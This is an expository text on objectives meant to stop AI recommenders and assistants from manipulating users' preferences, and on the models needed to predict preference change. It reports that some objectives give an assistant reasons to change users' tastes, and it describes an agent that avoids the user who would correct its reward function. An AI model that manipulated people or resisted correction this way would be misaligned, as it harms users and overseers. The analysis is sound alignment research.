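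The natural-shifts objective does no better. Left alone, Derek would go on dreaming of poetry, so the baseline preferences used to score his life are still the ambitious ones. The shift penalty can even reward the assistant for changing him. Suppose ambitious Derek values a step of poetry at +10, the changed Derek values it at −10, and both value a step without it at 0. The penalty for a step of poetry is −10 − 10 = −20, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the score. Using the absolute size of the shift would avoid this failure but would also penalise changes that are good for people. With equal weight on induced, initial and baseline preferences, the step scores (−10 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 3.3, which is higher than the score for leaving him alone. The hard constraint does protect Derek, because it forbids the change.

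Because preferences affect later choices, a system can also have a reason to prevent preference change. Carroll and colleagues describe a variant of the video game *Overcooked* in which a robot and a human share a kitchen. θ measures how much the human enjoys handling onions rather than delivering soup. It starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 1 every time the human puts an onion in a pot. After adding a single onion, the human would be happy to divide the work differently and deliver less soup. That is a loss according to the human's initial preferences, so the robot blocks the human's way to the onions, even when adding one would have improved the team's score.

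### Measuring again

Designers could measure preferences again from time to time, so that the objective takes into account people changing their minds. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that request and order fast food. An assistant that works from her initial preferences refuses, while one that measures her preferences again places the order.

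At step *k*, a system of the second kind chooses its action to maximise the rewards from then on, all scored by its current reward function R_θₖ. Its reward function may be different at the next step, so it may undo its own work. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function chooses its next action as if it would keep pursuing the present one. An agent that anticipates changes expects to act differently after an update. This usually leads to a worse outcome by its present reward function, so it has a reason to prevent the update. In the grid world of rocks and diamonds, the anticipating agent avoids the user, who would correct its reward program, and collects rocks. The agent that ignores future changes neither avoids the user nor flips the rewards, and it collects diamonds. One advantage of anticipation is that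 the agent will also protect a good reward function from accidents.

When the reward function represents a person's preferences, it changes when those preferences change. An assistant that anticipates such changes has a reason to keep Alice from changing her mind about fast food, and it needs a preference-dynamics model to work out how. An assistant that ignores future changes to its objective lacks that reason. However, as with counterfactual reward functions, the proof that it has nothing to gain from influence doesn't carry over to people, because Alice's preferences affect what she eats. The assistant must still forecast her choices and may gain by changing what she wants.

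Measuring preferences again also doesn't undo influence that has already happened. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, still gets his videos. The assistant pushes Derek into poetry and stops when it finds that he hates it, but it starts again if his old ambition returns. Measuring again works better for clickbait. A recommender that sticks to initial preferences serves clickbait forever because the user liked it at first, while one that measures again switches to ordinary news once the user is disillusioned.

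To tell a genuine change of mind from a product of the system, the designer needs a baseline prediction after all.

### What each objective has to predict

Since preferences are hidden, "indirectly" in the table means through choices or answers to questions, which people have to interpret.

| Objective | Prediction it needs | Does anyone ever observe the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | How the person's preferences would develop after the default action | Never, if the system acts differently |
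| Counterfactual reward function | Which reward function the safe policy would have led to | Never, if the system acts differently |
| Shift penalty | The same person's preferences under the system and under the baseline | Indirectly under the system, but never under both |
| Natural-shifts objective | The distribution of preferences under the baseline, and what people will do under the system | Preferences indirectly, in a separate group that gets the baseline; behaviour directly |
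| Hard constraint | The distribution of preference paths under the baseline and under each candidate policy | Indirectly, by comparing randomised groups, and only for policies that someone tries |
| Initial-preference objective | Preferences at the start, and later choices | Preferences indirectly; choices directly, but only after the system has acted |
| Present preferences, ignoring future changes to the objective | Preferences now, and later choices | Preferences indirectly; choices directly, but only after the system has acted |
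| Present preferences, anticipating those changes | Preferences now, later choices, and how the system's actions will change later preferences | Choices directly and later preferences indirectly, but only for the actions the system takes |

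## Building a model of how preferences change

Almost every prediction in that table depends on a rule for how a person's preferences change from one step to the next. Researchers have taken such rules from psychology, trained neural networks on records of users' choices, and prompted language models to act as the user.

### Equations from psychology

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three well-known psychological effects into rules for updating the preferences of a recommender's user. As in the shift penalty, u_t stands for the user's preferences at step *t* and x_t for the features of the recommended item. The user's rating is x_t · u_t plus noise. The paper's running example is Alice, who has little interest in sport but keeps getting sports videos.

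Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment on advertising, each extra viewing of an invented product raised people's ratings of its proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. The rule moves the user's preferences a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever the recommender shows:

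u_{t+1} = u_t + γ(x_t − u_t).

Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what turned out well and avoid what turned out badly. Here the change depends on a surprise term s_t, which compares the user's current rating with a weighted average of past ratings. After a pleasant surprise, preferences move towards the item, and after a disappointment they move towards its opposite:

u_{t+1} = u_t + γ|s_t|(±x_t − u_t).

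Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of feelings to return to their usual level. Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it, out of 100, three days later. In the rule, preferences drift back to a fixed baseline ū, and the recommended item does not appear at all:

u_{t+1} = u_t + γ(ū − u_t).

Suppose Alice's interest in sport is 0.2, a sports video counts as 1, and γ is 0.1. After she watches one sports video, her interest rises to 0.28 under mere exposure. Under operant conditioning, it rises to 0.22 if her past ratings averaged 0, but falls to 0.17 if they averaged 0.5, because the video is then worse than she expected. Under hedonic adaptation with a baseline of 0, it falls to 0.18, and it would have fallen by the same amount if she had watched a cookery video instead.

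These differences grow over time. Curmei and colleagues ran each rule against several simulated recommenders and found quite different long-run behaviour.

| Rule | Preferences in the long run | Role of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Settle on an item that the recommender keeps repeating, or wander if it varies the items | Decides where preferences end up |
| Operant conditioning | Swing between enthusiasm and boredom | Affects the size and speed of the swings |
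| Hedonic adaptation | Return to the baseline | None |

The swings happen because Alice's expectations lag behind her ratings. When she likes a video more than she expected, her interest rises, the recommender shows her more of the same, and her ratings rise too. Eventually her expectations catch up. A slightly disappointing video then lowers her interest, so she rates the next one lower and is disappointed further, until she has lost all interest. Once her expectations have fallen far enough, something else can surprise her and the cycle begins again.

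The choice of rule largely determines, before a designer looks at any data, how much influence there is for an anti-manipulation objective to prevent. If hedonic adaptation were the only cause of preference change, preferences would follow the same path under every recommender. No objective could then create an incentive to influence them, and a penalty for departing from a baseline policy would have nothing to penalise. Under mere exposure, almost everything a recommender does influences preferences.

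Real people presumably show all three effects to some degree. When Curmei and colleagues added a little hedonic adaptation to the other rules, it pulled preferences towards the baseline, but they still wandered or swung.

With this approach, the designer assumes the form of the rule and has to learn only a few numbers, such as γ and the baseline. Curmei and colleagues did not estimate these numbers from real users, and they do not claim that their equations would fit such users well. For example, the equations do not distinguish between being shown a video and watching it. A platform could still check the equations' predictions. The equation for mere exposure predicts fairly steady ratings even as the content changes, while the one for operant conditioning predicts swings. The researchers know of no psychological evidence for such swings, so their equation for operant conditioning may be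 wrong.

An explicit equation at least makes implausible consequences easy to spot. For example, Curmei and colleagues criticise an earlier model because it implies that repeated recommendations make a user's interest in a topic grow without limit.

They also used mere exposure to show how ordinary measures of quality can go wrong. They built a recommender that shows users only items in the direction their tastes have just moved. If tastes are fixed, it does worse than a standard recommender. If tastes follow mere exposure, it achieves higher ratings and more varied viewing, because it keeps pushing users toward new tastes. A platform that judged recommenders by engagement and diversity would prefer this one, even though it gets those results by deliberately changing users' tastes.

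### Learning from records of choices

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* tries to learn the rule for preference change from data that platforms already have. A platform knows which list of items, or slate, it showed a user at each step and which item the user chose. The user's preferences are hidden, along with everything else that affects how they develop. Training works as follows:

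1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, takes the user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. An assumed choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to give the probability that the user will choose each item.
3. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the user's actual choice and adjusts the network to make that choice more likely.

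The training data never include people's preferences. The network learns to output the preferences that best predict people's choices when passed through the choice model.

The choice model is a standard one from economics, called the conditional logit. The probability of choosing item *x* is proportional to

(share of *x* in the slate) × exp(β × x · u_t),

where β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Suppose a slate is half cookery and half politics, and a user values cookery at 0.8 and politics at 0.2. She chooses cookery 65% of the time if β is 1 and 92% of the time if β is 4. A designer who sees her choose cookery 65% of the time and wrongly assumes that β is 4 will conclude that she values it only 0.15 more than politics, when the real difference is 0.6.

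The study treats a known choice model as almost a necessity, because learning it from the data as well would be difficult. Algorithms exist for learning both how a hidden state changes and how it produces behaviour, but the best-known one requires the state to change linearly and the designer to know how many dimensions it has. Neither condition is likely to hold for people. The study also points out that earlier simulations of preference shift assumed the entire rule for preference change, so assuming only the link from preferences to choices is an improvement.

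To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designer simulates its interactions with a user. The new recommender picks a slate, the trained network and choice model produce a simulated choice, and the designer adds the slate and choice to the history as if they were real. Repeating this process gives one possible future, or roll-out, and averaging many roll-outs gives a forecast. The forecast may be inaccurate if the new recommender produces histories unlike any in the network's training data.

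Checking estimates of preferences requires knowing the true preferences, so the study used simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and at each step it drifts towards more "convenient" tastes, meaning ones that the user expects would make their future feed more enjoyable. Curmei and colleagues object that the study took this rule from an economic theory without discussing whether it applies to recommenders. In two regions of the circle, users also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to satisfy. The designers included these regions so that a recommender would benefit from manipulation. The experiment can therefore test whether the method copes with manipulation, but it cannot measure how common manipulation is.

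The study trained the network on 7,500 simulated histories of length 10 and tested it on another 2,500. It compared the network with exact inference, which uses the true rules of preference change to calculate the best possible estimate from the same history. The network did about as well without access to those rules.

It also did nearly as well when the choice model had the wrong values of β across the circle. Larger errors in β worsened both the estimates and the predictions of users' choices. A platform can observe those choices, so it could compare several choice models by how well each predicts them.

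The network could also forecast how preferences would develop under random recommendations, the study's baseline. Averaged over 1,000 simulated users, its forecast looked similar to how preferences actually developed. This test was easier than it sounds, because half of the histories came from a recommender that showed the baseline's own slate 80% of the time, so the network had been trained on plenty of data very similar to the baseline. A platform that has always personalised its feed would have much less such data. The separate network for counterfactual preferences, on which the penalty relies, was somewhat less accurate.

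The study then tested the shift penalty. It first trained and scored recommenders using the true dynamics, so that errors in the learned model would not affect the result. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
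| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

For the long-horizon recommender, the penalty lowered engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. The combined score is the sum of the other three columns, including the penalty terms. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so the large rise mostly shows that the training worked.

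The two middle columns are more informative. Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got its high engagement from items that users would have valued at roughly nothing by their original preferences. With the penalty, they would have valued its items at 6.21. This is good evidence that the penalty can do its job when the model of preference change is perfect. (Recommenders trained inside the learned model had estimated scores that differed from their true ones.)

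This method assumes much less about how preferences change than the psychological equations do, but it needs far more data. It still assumes the choice model, and that past recommenders varied enough for the network to predict the effects of a new one. Real users may also be harder to model than simulated ones, since their preferences depend on beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect from their feed.

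### Language models in place of people

A language model has learned from large amounts of text by and about people. A designer can describe a person to the model and ask how that person would react, instead of writing an equation or collecting years of logs. This assumes that patterns in text can be used to predict how a particular person changes in response to a particular influence.

Designers already use language models to simulate users for recommender systems. *Diagnostic-Guided Dynamic Profile Optimization for LLM-based User Simulators in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) points out that many of these simulators write a profile of the user once, at the start, so the profile can't follow the user's changing interests. A simulator with a fixed profile assumes that preferences stay the same, so it is useless as a model of how they change.

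The most encouraging evidence comes from survey experiments. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 American experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of people with and without each treatment, and took the difference as the predicted effect. According to a review, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85.

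But the predicted effects were too large. The review gives a calibration slope of 0.56, so when GPT-4 predicted a difference of 10 points, the real difference was typically nearer 6. In a further set of very large experiments, the correlation was only 0.39. A rough ranking may be enough for choosing which message to test on real people, but a shift penalty also requires accurate effect sizes.

Further training on human data can help models predict human behavior. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions even for unseen studies.

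### Matching answers without matching change

A language model can predict people's opinions well without being able to predict what would change them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) measured both abilities in an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment tested 11 ways of influencing people's beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies and their willingness to act. Three small, older language models predicted each participant's responses from that person's profile.

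The language models' average error on individual answers was only 1.07 times that of two simple regressions, but their average error on the effects of the interventions was 2.1 times as large, at about 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with just over 4. Li and Ji tried to make the answers more realistic by giving the models examples of how similar people had answered. This produced the most accurate individual answers of any prompt, but made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of climate action, the error in the effect rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

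One problem is that the models linked attitudes and actions too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 among one model's simulated people. A recommender that relied on such a model would tend to overestimate how often people who accept an idea also act on it.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against official vaccination records from two field experiments that encouraged people in Ghana and Sweden to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the data reserved for testing. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

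Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on a pilot sample made up of a fifth of the trial's participants. The predicted vaccination rates became accurate, but the predicted effects mostly copied the pilot. The payment had happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points in the pilot, and models trained on it alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Across all the treatments, the models' errors were no easier to distinguish from chance than those of a forecast of no effect. The trials were too small to rule out that the models had learned something about the interventions, but they give no reason to think so.

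This is again the difference between observing and intervening. A language model trained on a recommender's logs could learn to imitate that recommender's users very well without learning how a different recommender would affect them.

### Simulated people in conversation

Conversation ought to suit language models better, since it consists of text. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their view. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

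The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.178, so newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so averaging several of them probably wouldn't help much.

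In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to change people's opinions, and asked people for their opinion after each of its messages. About half the people barely changed their opinions. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then partly changed back. A model fitted only to opinions before and after the conversation would miss this pattern.

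They then compared two kinds of simulated listener. One was an ordinary language model playing a person. The other kept an explicit network of related beliefs, each with a probability, and every argument raised or lowered some of those probabilities. A language model wrote the second listener's replies, but the network determined its beliefs. Another language model rated how human the conversations looked, out of 100. Conversations with real people scored 80, those with the belief network 81, and those with the ordinary language model 65.

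A language model's opinion of what looks human is weak evidence. When Moore and colleagues compared the two simulated listeners' final beliefs with those of real people, the listeners were almost equally accurate. They differed more when the persuader simply repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. Repetition moved the ordinary language model more than GPT-5's real arguments did. In one case it shifted the simulated belief by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.003 for the arguments. The belief network moved less for repetition than for arguments. Real people heard only GPT-5's arguments, so the experiment assumes that they would ignore repetition. This assumption is plausible over four messages, though the mere exposure effect is a reason for caution about longer periods.

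The choice of simulated listener also changed which persuader looked best. Of six persuaders, bare repetition came second with the ordinary language model and last with the belief network. An objective that penalised influence would therefore penalise different behaviour depending on which listener the designer used.

Errors can also build up when simulated people talk to one another. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded discussions among 2,788 people in groups of four, then gave each person a simulated twin with the same background and starting opinion. After a discussion, the spread of private opinions within a group shrank by 0.10 on average among real people and by 0.34 among twins run by a small Llama model. In one discussion, a person distrusted mainstream news throughout, while the twin announced a change of mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

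Training the model on other groups' discussions brought the figure to 0.06, slightly less convergence than among real people. Even then, the twins were less accurate when they continued from their own earlier messages than from what people had actually written. Any forecast of preferences under a new recommender has to continue from the model's own earlier predictions, because the later part of the real history doesn't exist yet.

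Language models may also be poor at predicting how people would have changed without the system. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used language models to simulate people who had answered repeated surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. They varied the prompts by changing the date, adding news from the time or adding made-up events. For three of the four models, accuracy on one wave of the survey stayed within about half a percentage point across these prompts. The models usually recognised the date they were given, but this did not consistently improve their predictions of what people thought at that time.

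## Why behaviour does not show whether preferences have changed

Platforms can't observe preferences, so they usually judge a model of preference change by how well it predicts what people choose. But two models can predict every choice equally well even when only one of them implies that the system has changed anyone's preferences.

### Born keen or made keen

Suppose a platform recommends political videos one at a time and records whether each user clicks. In the fixed-taste model of these users, nobody ever changes. Each user has a fixed probability p of clicking, and across users these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the habit model, everyone starts out alike and changes with experience. A user who has clicked on k of the first n videos clicks on the next one with probability

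(1 + k) / (2 + n).

Everyone therefore starts at 1/2. Each click raises the probability of the next, and each video the user ignores lowers it.

Take a user who clicks, clicks again and then ignores the third video. In the habit model, the probability of this history is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. In the fixed-taste model, a user with click probability p produces it with probability p²(1 − p), and the average over all users is

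∫ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

Both models give any particular sequence with k clicks in n recommendations the same probability, k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the clicks. So the platform could not use clicks to choose between the models, however many users it observed.

Longer histories don't distinguish the two models either. In the habit model, each user's click rate eventually settles, and the settled rates are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a thousand videos, some users love politics and some avoid it, whichever model is true. In the fixed-taste model they arrived with those preferences, while in the habit model they developed them on the platform, and chance in the first few clicks strongly influenced which preference each user developed.

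Now suppose the platform introduces autoplay, which plays three political videos to every new user, and suppose a forced play affects a user exactly as a click does. The fixed-taste model predicts that users will click on the next video 1/2 of the time on average, because nobody's tastes have changed. The habit model predicts that they will click on it (1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 4/5 of the time.

In the platform's logs, 4/5 of users who chose to click three times go on to click a fourth time. Both models predict this figure, so it does not show whether users' preferences have changed. In the fixed-taste model, it arises because most people who click three times in a row were already keen before they started.

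A neural network trained to predict users' next choices would learn the figure of 4/5. If a designer simulated autoplay by adding three clicks to a new user's history, the network would again predict 4/5, which is right only if the habit model is true. A shift penalty based on this forecast would include a rise of 30 percentage points that might never happen. A designer who assumed fixed tastes would forecast no rise, and might be just as wrong. Turning autoplay on for a random half of new users would distinguish the models, but the existing logs contain no such experiment.

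### State dependence and heterogeneity

Economists faced this problem long before recommender systems existed. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. One is true state dependence, in which the experience itself changes a person's preferences, prices or constraints, so that an otherwise identical person without the experience would behave differently. The other is heterogeneity, or lasting, unmeasured differences between people. Heterogeneity produces spurious state dependence because past unemployment is evidence of these differences. A policy that reduces unemployment today also reduces it years later if the dependence is true, but not if it is spurious.

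Heckman pictures each person drawing balls from an urn, where a red ball means that the event happens. Under heterogeneity, people have different urns whose contents never change. Under state dependence, they start with identical urns, and drawing a red ball adds more red ones. In the click example, every draw adds one ball of the colour drawn. Heckman notes that even records of the same people over time can't separate the two explanations here if the fixed urns vary in a particular way, such as an even spread. Such records can separate them if red and black draws add different numbers of balls.

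Suppose that a click adds a red ball but ignoring a video adds nothing. Clicking and then ignoring has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while ignoring and then clicking has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With fixed tastes, the two orders would be equally common, so the platform could reject fixed tastes by counting how often each occurs. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) gives a general version of this test. If each person's tastes are stable and nothing else links one choice to the next, reordering periods in which people faced the same circumstances should not change the probability of a history of choices.

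Failing the test does not prove that clicks change people, because tastes may also drift for reasons unrelated to the platform. Another of Heckman's urns represents this drift. After each draw, someone swaps a random handful of balls for others, regardless of the colour drawn. Recent choices then predict the next choice better than old ones do, even though no choice affects later ones. A designer needs to distinguish this drift from influence, because a shift penalty with a natural-change baseline should penalise influence but not drift.

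Recent statistical methods try to measure state dependence while allowing for heterogeneity. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) and *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) both do so by assuming a logit choice model and following the same people over several periods. A simple case shows why the logit assumption is useful. Suppose that a click multiplies the odds of clicking on the next video by some factor, and that tastes are otherwise fixed. Compare two histories:

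- click, click, ignore, ignore;
- click, ignore, click, ignore.

For a person who clicks on the first item, the probability of "click, click, ignore, ignore" divided by the probability of "click, ignore, click, ignore" equals the factor by which a click multiplies the odds of clicking on the next item, whatever the person's taste for politics. If the first sequence is twice as common as the second, a click doubles those odds.

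However, the calculation is valid only if the assumptions hold. If tastes drift, clicks will bunch together and the method will count the drift as an effect of clicking. The method can also miss a real effect. In the habit model, the two histories are equally common, so the estimated effect of clicks would be zero, even though clicks created all the differences between users.

Heckman used data on married American women from 1968 onward. Among those past their childbearing years, having worked before made a woman more likely to work now, even after he allowed for quite general kinds of heterogeneity. Methods that handled heterogeneity badly greatly exaggerated the effect. Later estimates also depended on the assumptions. According to *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models*, economists agreed until fairly recently that heterogeneity was very important for women's employment,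 but it became much less important when a 1999 study by Hyslop allowed the random influences on a woman's choice to persist from one period to the next. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) calls separating true from spurious dynamics a key issue for models of competing firms too.

### Changed tastes or changed skills

Even true state dependence need not involve a change in preferences. Heckman estimated that 49% of the effect of past work on later employment came from higher wages, since experience raises what a woman can earn. The rest could include a greater liking for work, but also the fixed costs of starting and leaving a job, and skills built up at home. (The split depends on the assumption that local unemployment affects employment only through wages, which Heckman says one could easily challenge.)

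Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, go much further. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar across people, and explain apparent changes of taste by changes in prices, incomes, knowledge or skill. Their main example is a person who likes good music more the more she hears. In their account, she has always wanted the same thing, musical appreciation. Listening builds what they call consumption capital, here an ear for music, so each hour produces more appreciation than the last.

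Suppose she values a unit of appreciation at 2 and an hour spent on something else at 4. At first, an hour of music gives her one unit, worth 2, so she does something else. After some training it gives her three units, worth 6, so she listens. She would make the same choices if an hour of music always gave her one unit and the value she puts on a unit rose from 2 to 6.

Stigler and Becker treat heroin similarly. The user wants euphoria, and his taste for it never changes, but each dose makes future euphoria harder to produce. If his demand for euphoria falls little as it becomes harder to produce, he takes more heroin over time while getting less euphoria. They add that someone who foresees this and takes heroin anyway is better off than he would be if somebody stopped him. They reach this conclusion by treating his tastes as fixed. If we assume instead that the drug gave him a craving he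 never wanted, the same behaviour looks much more like harm.

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and want economists to judge it by how much it explains. It does have some testable consequences. For instance, they argue that users of harmfully addictive goods should respond little to price, while people with a beneficial habit, such as listening to music, should respond a lot. But a theory in which tastes change could presumably predict the same pattern.

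This ambiguity is worse than the one in the click example. The fixed-taste and habit models predict different effects from autoplay, so an experiment could distinguish them. But a description in terms of taste and one in terms of skill can predict the same choices in every circumstance, including any experiment.

An economist who only wants to forecast behaviour can attribute a change in it to preferences or to something else, whichever is more convenient. The choice matters to the designer of an anti-manipulation objective, because the objective treats preferences differently from everything else. Suppose Diana comes to love exercise after a nudge from her AI trainer. If the designer records this as a new preference, a shift penalty applies. If the designer records it as improved fitness, which makes the same workout more pleasant, no penalty applies. Similarly, Bob could be described as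 always having wanted to know what is really going on, and as having changed only his beliefs about where to find out. An objective that protected only his "tastes" would then allow the conspiracy videos. Protecting beliefs and skills as well would solve that problem, but it would also restrict teaching.

### Choices made with tomorrow in mind

In the click example, users respond only to the video in front of them, but real users often think ahead. Someone may skip a video he would enjoy so that his feed doesn't fill up with similar ones.

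Economists describe such behaviour with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several options and each choice affects the situation she faces next. The value of option k in situation x is

v_k(x) = u_k(x) + δ × E[V(x′)].

Here u_k(x) is the immediate utility and V(x′) is the value of continuing from the next situation. The discount factor, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the person cares about the next period compared with this one. Random shocks also affect each choice. Given an assumed distribution for the shocks, the observed choice probabilities determine the differences between the values v_k, but not the utilities u_k.

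John Rust showed in 1994 that choice data can't identify these models without further assumptions. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that those assumptions must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the utilities of one reference option. An analyst may pick any values for these, and for each combination, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data perfectly. Part of the reason is that K options and X situations give K × X utilities to find, but choices provide only (K − 1) × X independent probabilities.

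Suppose 73% of viewers watch the first episode of a drama tonight. Tomorrow, 88% of those who saw it watch the second episode, compared with 50% of those who didn't. Under the usual logit assumption, watching tonight has about 1 unit more value than doing something else. Tomorrow the difference is about 2 units for those who saw the first episode and 0 for the others. The table gives three accounts of a typical viewer that fit these figures equally well. All three set the utility of doing something else tonight to 0.

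| Account of the viewer | Discount factor | Utility of the first episode | Utility of the second, having seen the first | Utility of stopping after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives for tonight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Plans ahead | 0.9 | −0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hates cliffhangers | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | −1.4 |

The viewing figures are the same whether the viewer plans ahead or hates cliffhangers. If she plans ahead, she finds the first episode slightly tedious but watches it because it makes the second one better. If she hates cliffhangers, she enjoys the first episode but watches the second mostly to end the discomfort of not knowing what happens. A recommender that creates a discomfort and then relieves it seems rather different from one that leads people to something they love.

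Fixing the discount factor would rule out some of these accounts but not all. The viewer who plans ahead and the one who hates cliffhangers have the same discount factor. They differ in what the analyst assumes about the reference option, doing something else. The viewing figures imply the planner's utilities for both episodes if the analyst sets the utility of stopping after the first episode to 0, and those of the viewer who hates cliffhangers if the analyst sets it to −1.4. Magnac and Thesmar show that, with the discount factor and the distribution of shocks fixed, one can still recover a narrower quantity. In the example, this is how much better it is to watch tonight and do something else tomorrow than to do something else on both days. It is −0.3 for the planner and 1 − 0.9 × 1.4, or about −0.3, for the viewer who hates cliffhangers.

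### Which predictions survive

An analyst who can't identify a person's utilities may still be able to predict what that person will do. Suppose the platform puts an advert before the first episode, and the advert lowers the value of watching by 0.5 units for the viewer. Because this reduction is the same in all three accounts, they all predict that viewing falls from 73% to 62%.

Suppose the platform instead shows everyone who skips the first episode a short recap that leaves them in the same position as if they had watched it. Tonight's choice then doesn't affect tomorrow, so it depends only on the utility of the first episode itself. The first episode is still watched by 73% of viewers if they care only about tonight or hate cliffhangers, but by only 43% if they plan ahead.

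The recap could also mislead a designer who is looking for preference change. If viewers plan ahead, their viewing falls by 30 percentage points even though their preferences stay the same. A designer using a choice model that ignores the future would infer that their interest in the first episode had fallen from 1 to −0.3. The 2022 study of the shift penalty uses such a model, in which choices depend only on how much users value the items in front of them.

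*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) establishes in general which predictions can still be identified from behaviour when the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks are known.

| Change to predict | Do choices identify the resulting behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to a utility, as with the advert | Yes |
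| Removing an option | Yes, with extra conditions if some situations disappear too |
| Changing how choices lead to later situations, as with the recap | Generally not |
| Changing a utility by a percentage | Only in special cases |
| Giving one group the utilities of another | Only in special cases |

Predicting whether people end up better off is harder still. The data must identify the behaviour, and even that is not enough.

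A recommender is largely a rule for what a user sees next, given what she has just done. Replacing it with random recommendations, one of the baselines that shift penalties and path-specific objectives use, therefore changes how her choices lead to later situations. Past choices generally aren't enough to predict behaviour after this kind of change. So even if a platform knew that nobody's preferences ever changed, it might be unable to predict from its logs what forward-looking users would click on under that baseline.

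Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show that this matters in practice. They examined a model of how American landowners decide whether to plant crops, which assumed that certain costs of switching land use were zero. They rejected that assumption after using farmland resale prices as evidence of what the land was worth to its owners. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to crop returns. But for a higher cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause, the two models could predict effects in opposite directions.

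*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) warns that conclusions about welfare may depend on assumptions such as "doing something else is worth 0", which analysts often describe as a harmless normalisation, like choosing where to put zero on a thermometer. It recommends predictions about observable quantities, such as choice probabilities, as the safest. By that standard, penalising how far people's choices depart from the baseline is safer than penalising how far their utilities depart from it. But it is a cruder safeguard, because people's choices can change for many reasons besides a change in what they want.

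### Extra data and assumptions

One way to find the discount factor is to look for something that affects the future but not the present. Suppose the platform offers two dramas with equally enjoyable first episodes, but one has two episodes and the other has ten. If viewers are keener to start the longer one, they are presumably thinking ahead, and the size of the difference is evidence of how much they care about later episodes. Magnac and Thesmar prove that a restriction of this type can identify the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2018) study restrictions on the immediate utilities themselves, which may leave several possible values for the discount factor.

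Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that assumptions about the general shape of utilities can also sometimes identify both the discount factor and the utilities, without fixing the utility of any reference option. They studied farmers in one Iowa county between 2012 and 2023, assuming that higher market profitability never makes farmers worse off. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, this put the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, below the 0.9 to 0.99 that most studies assume. A similarly safe assumption is harder to find for videos. For example, more videos on a favourite topic aren't always better, because people get bored.

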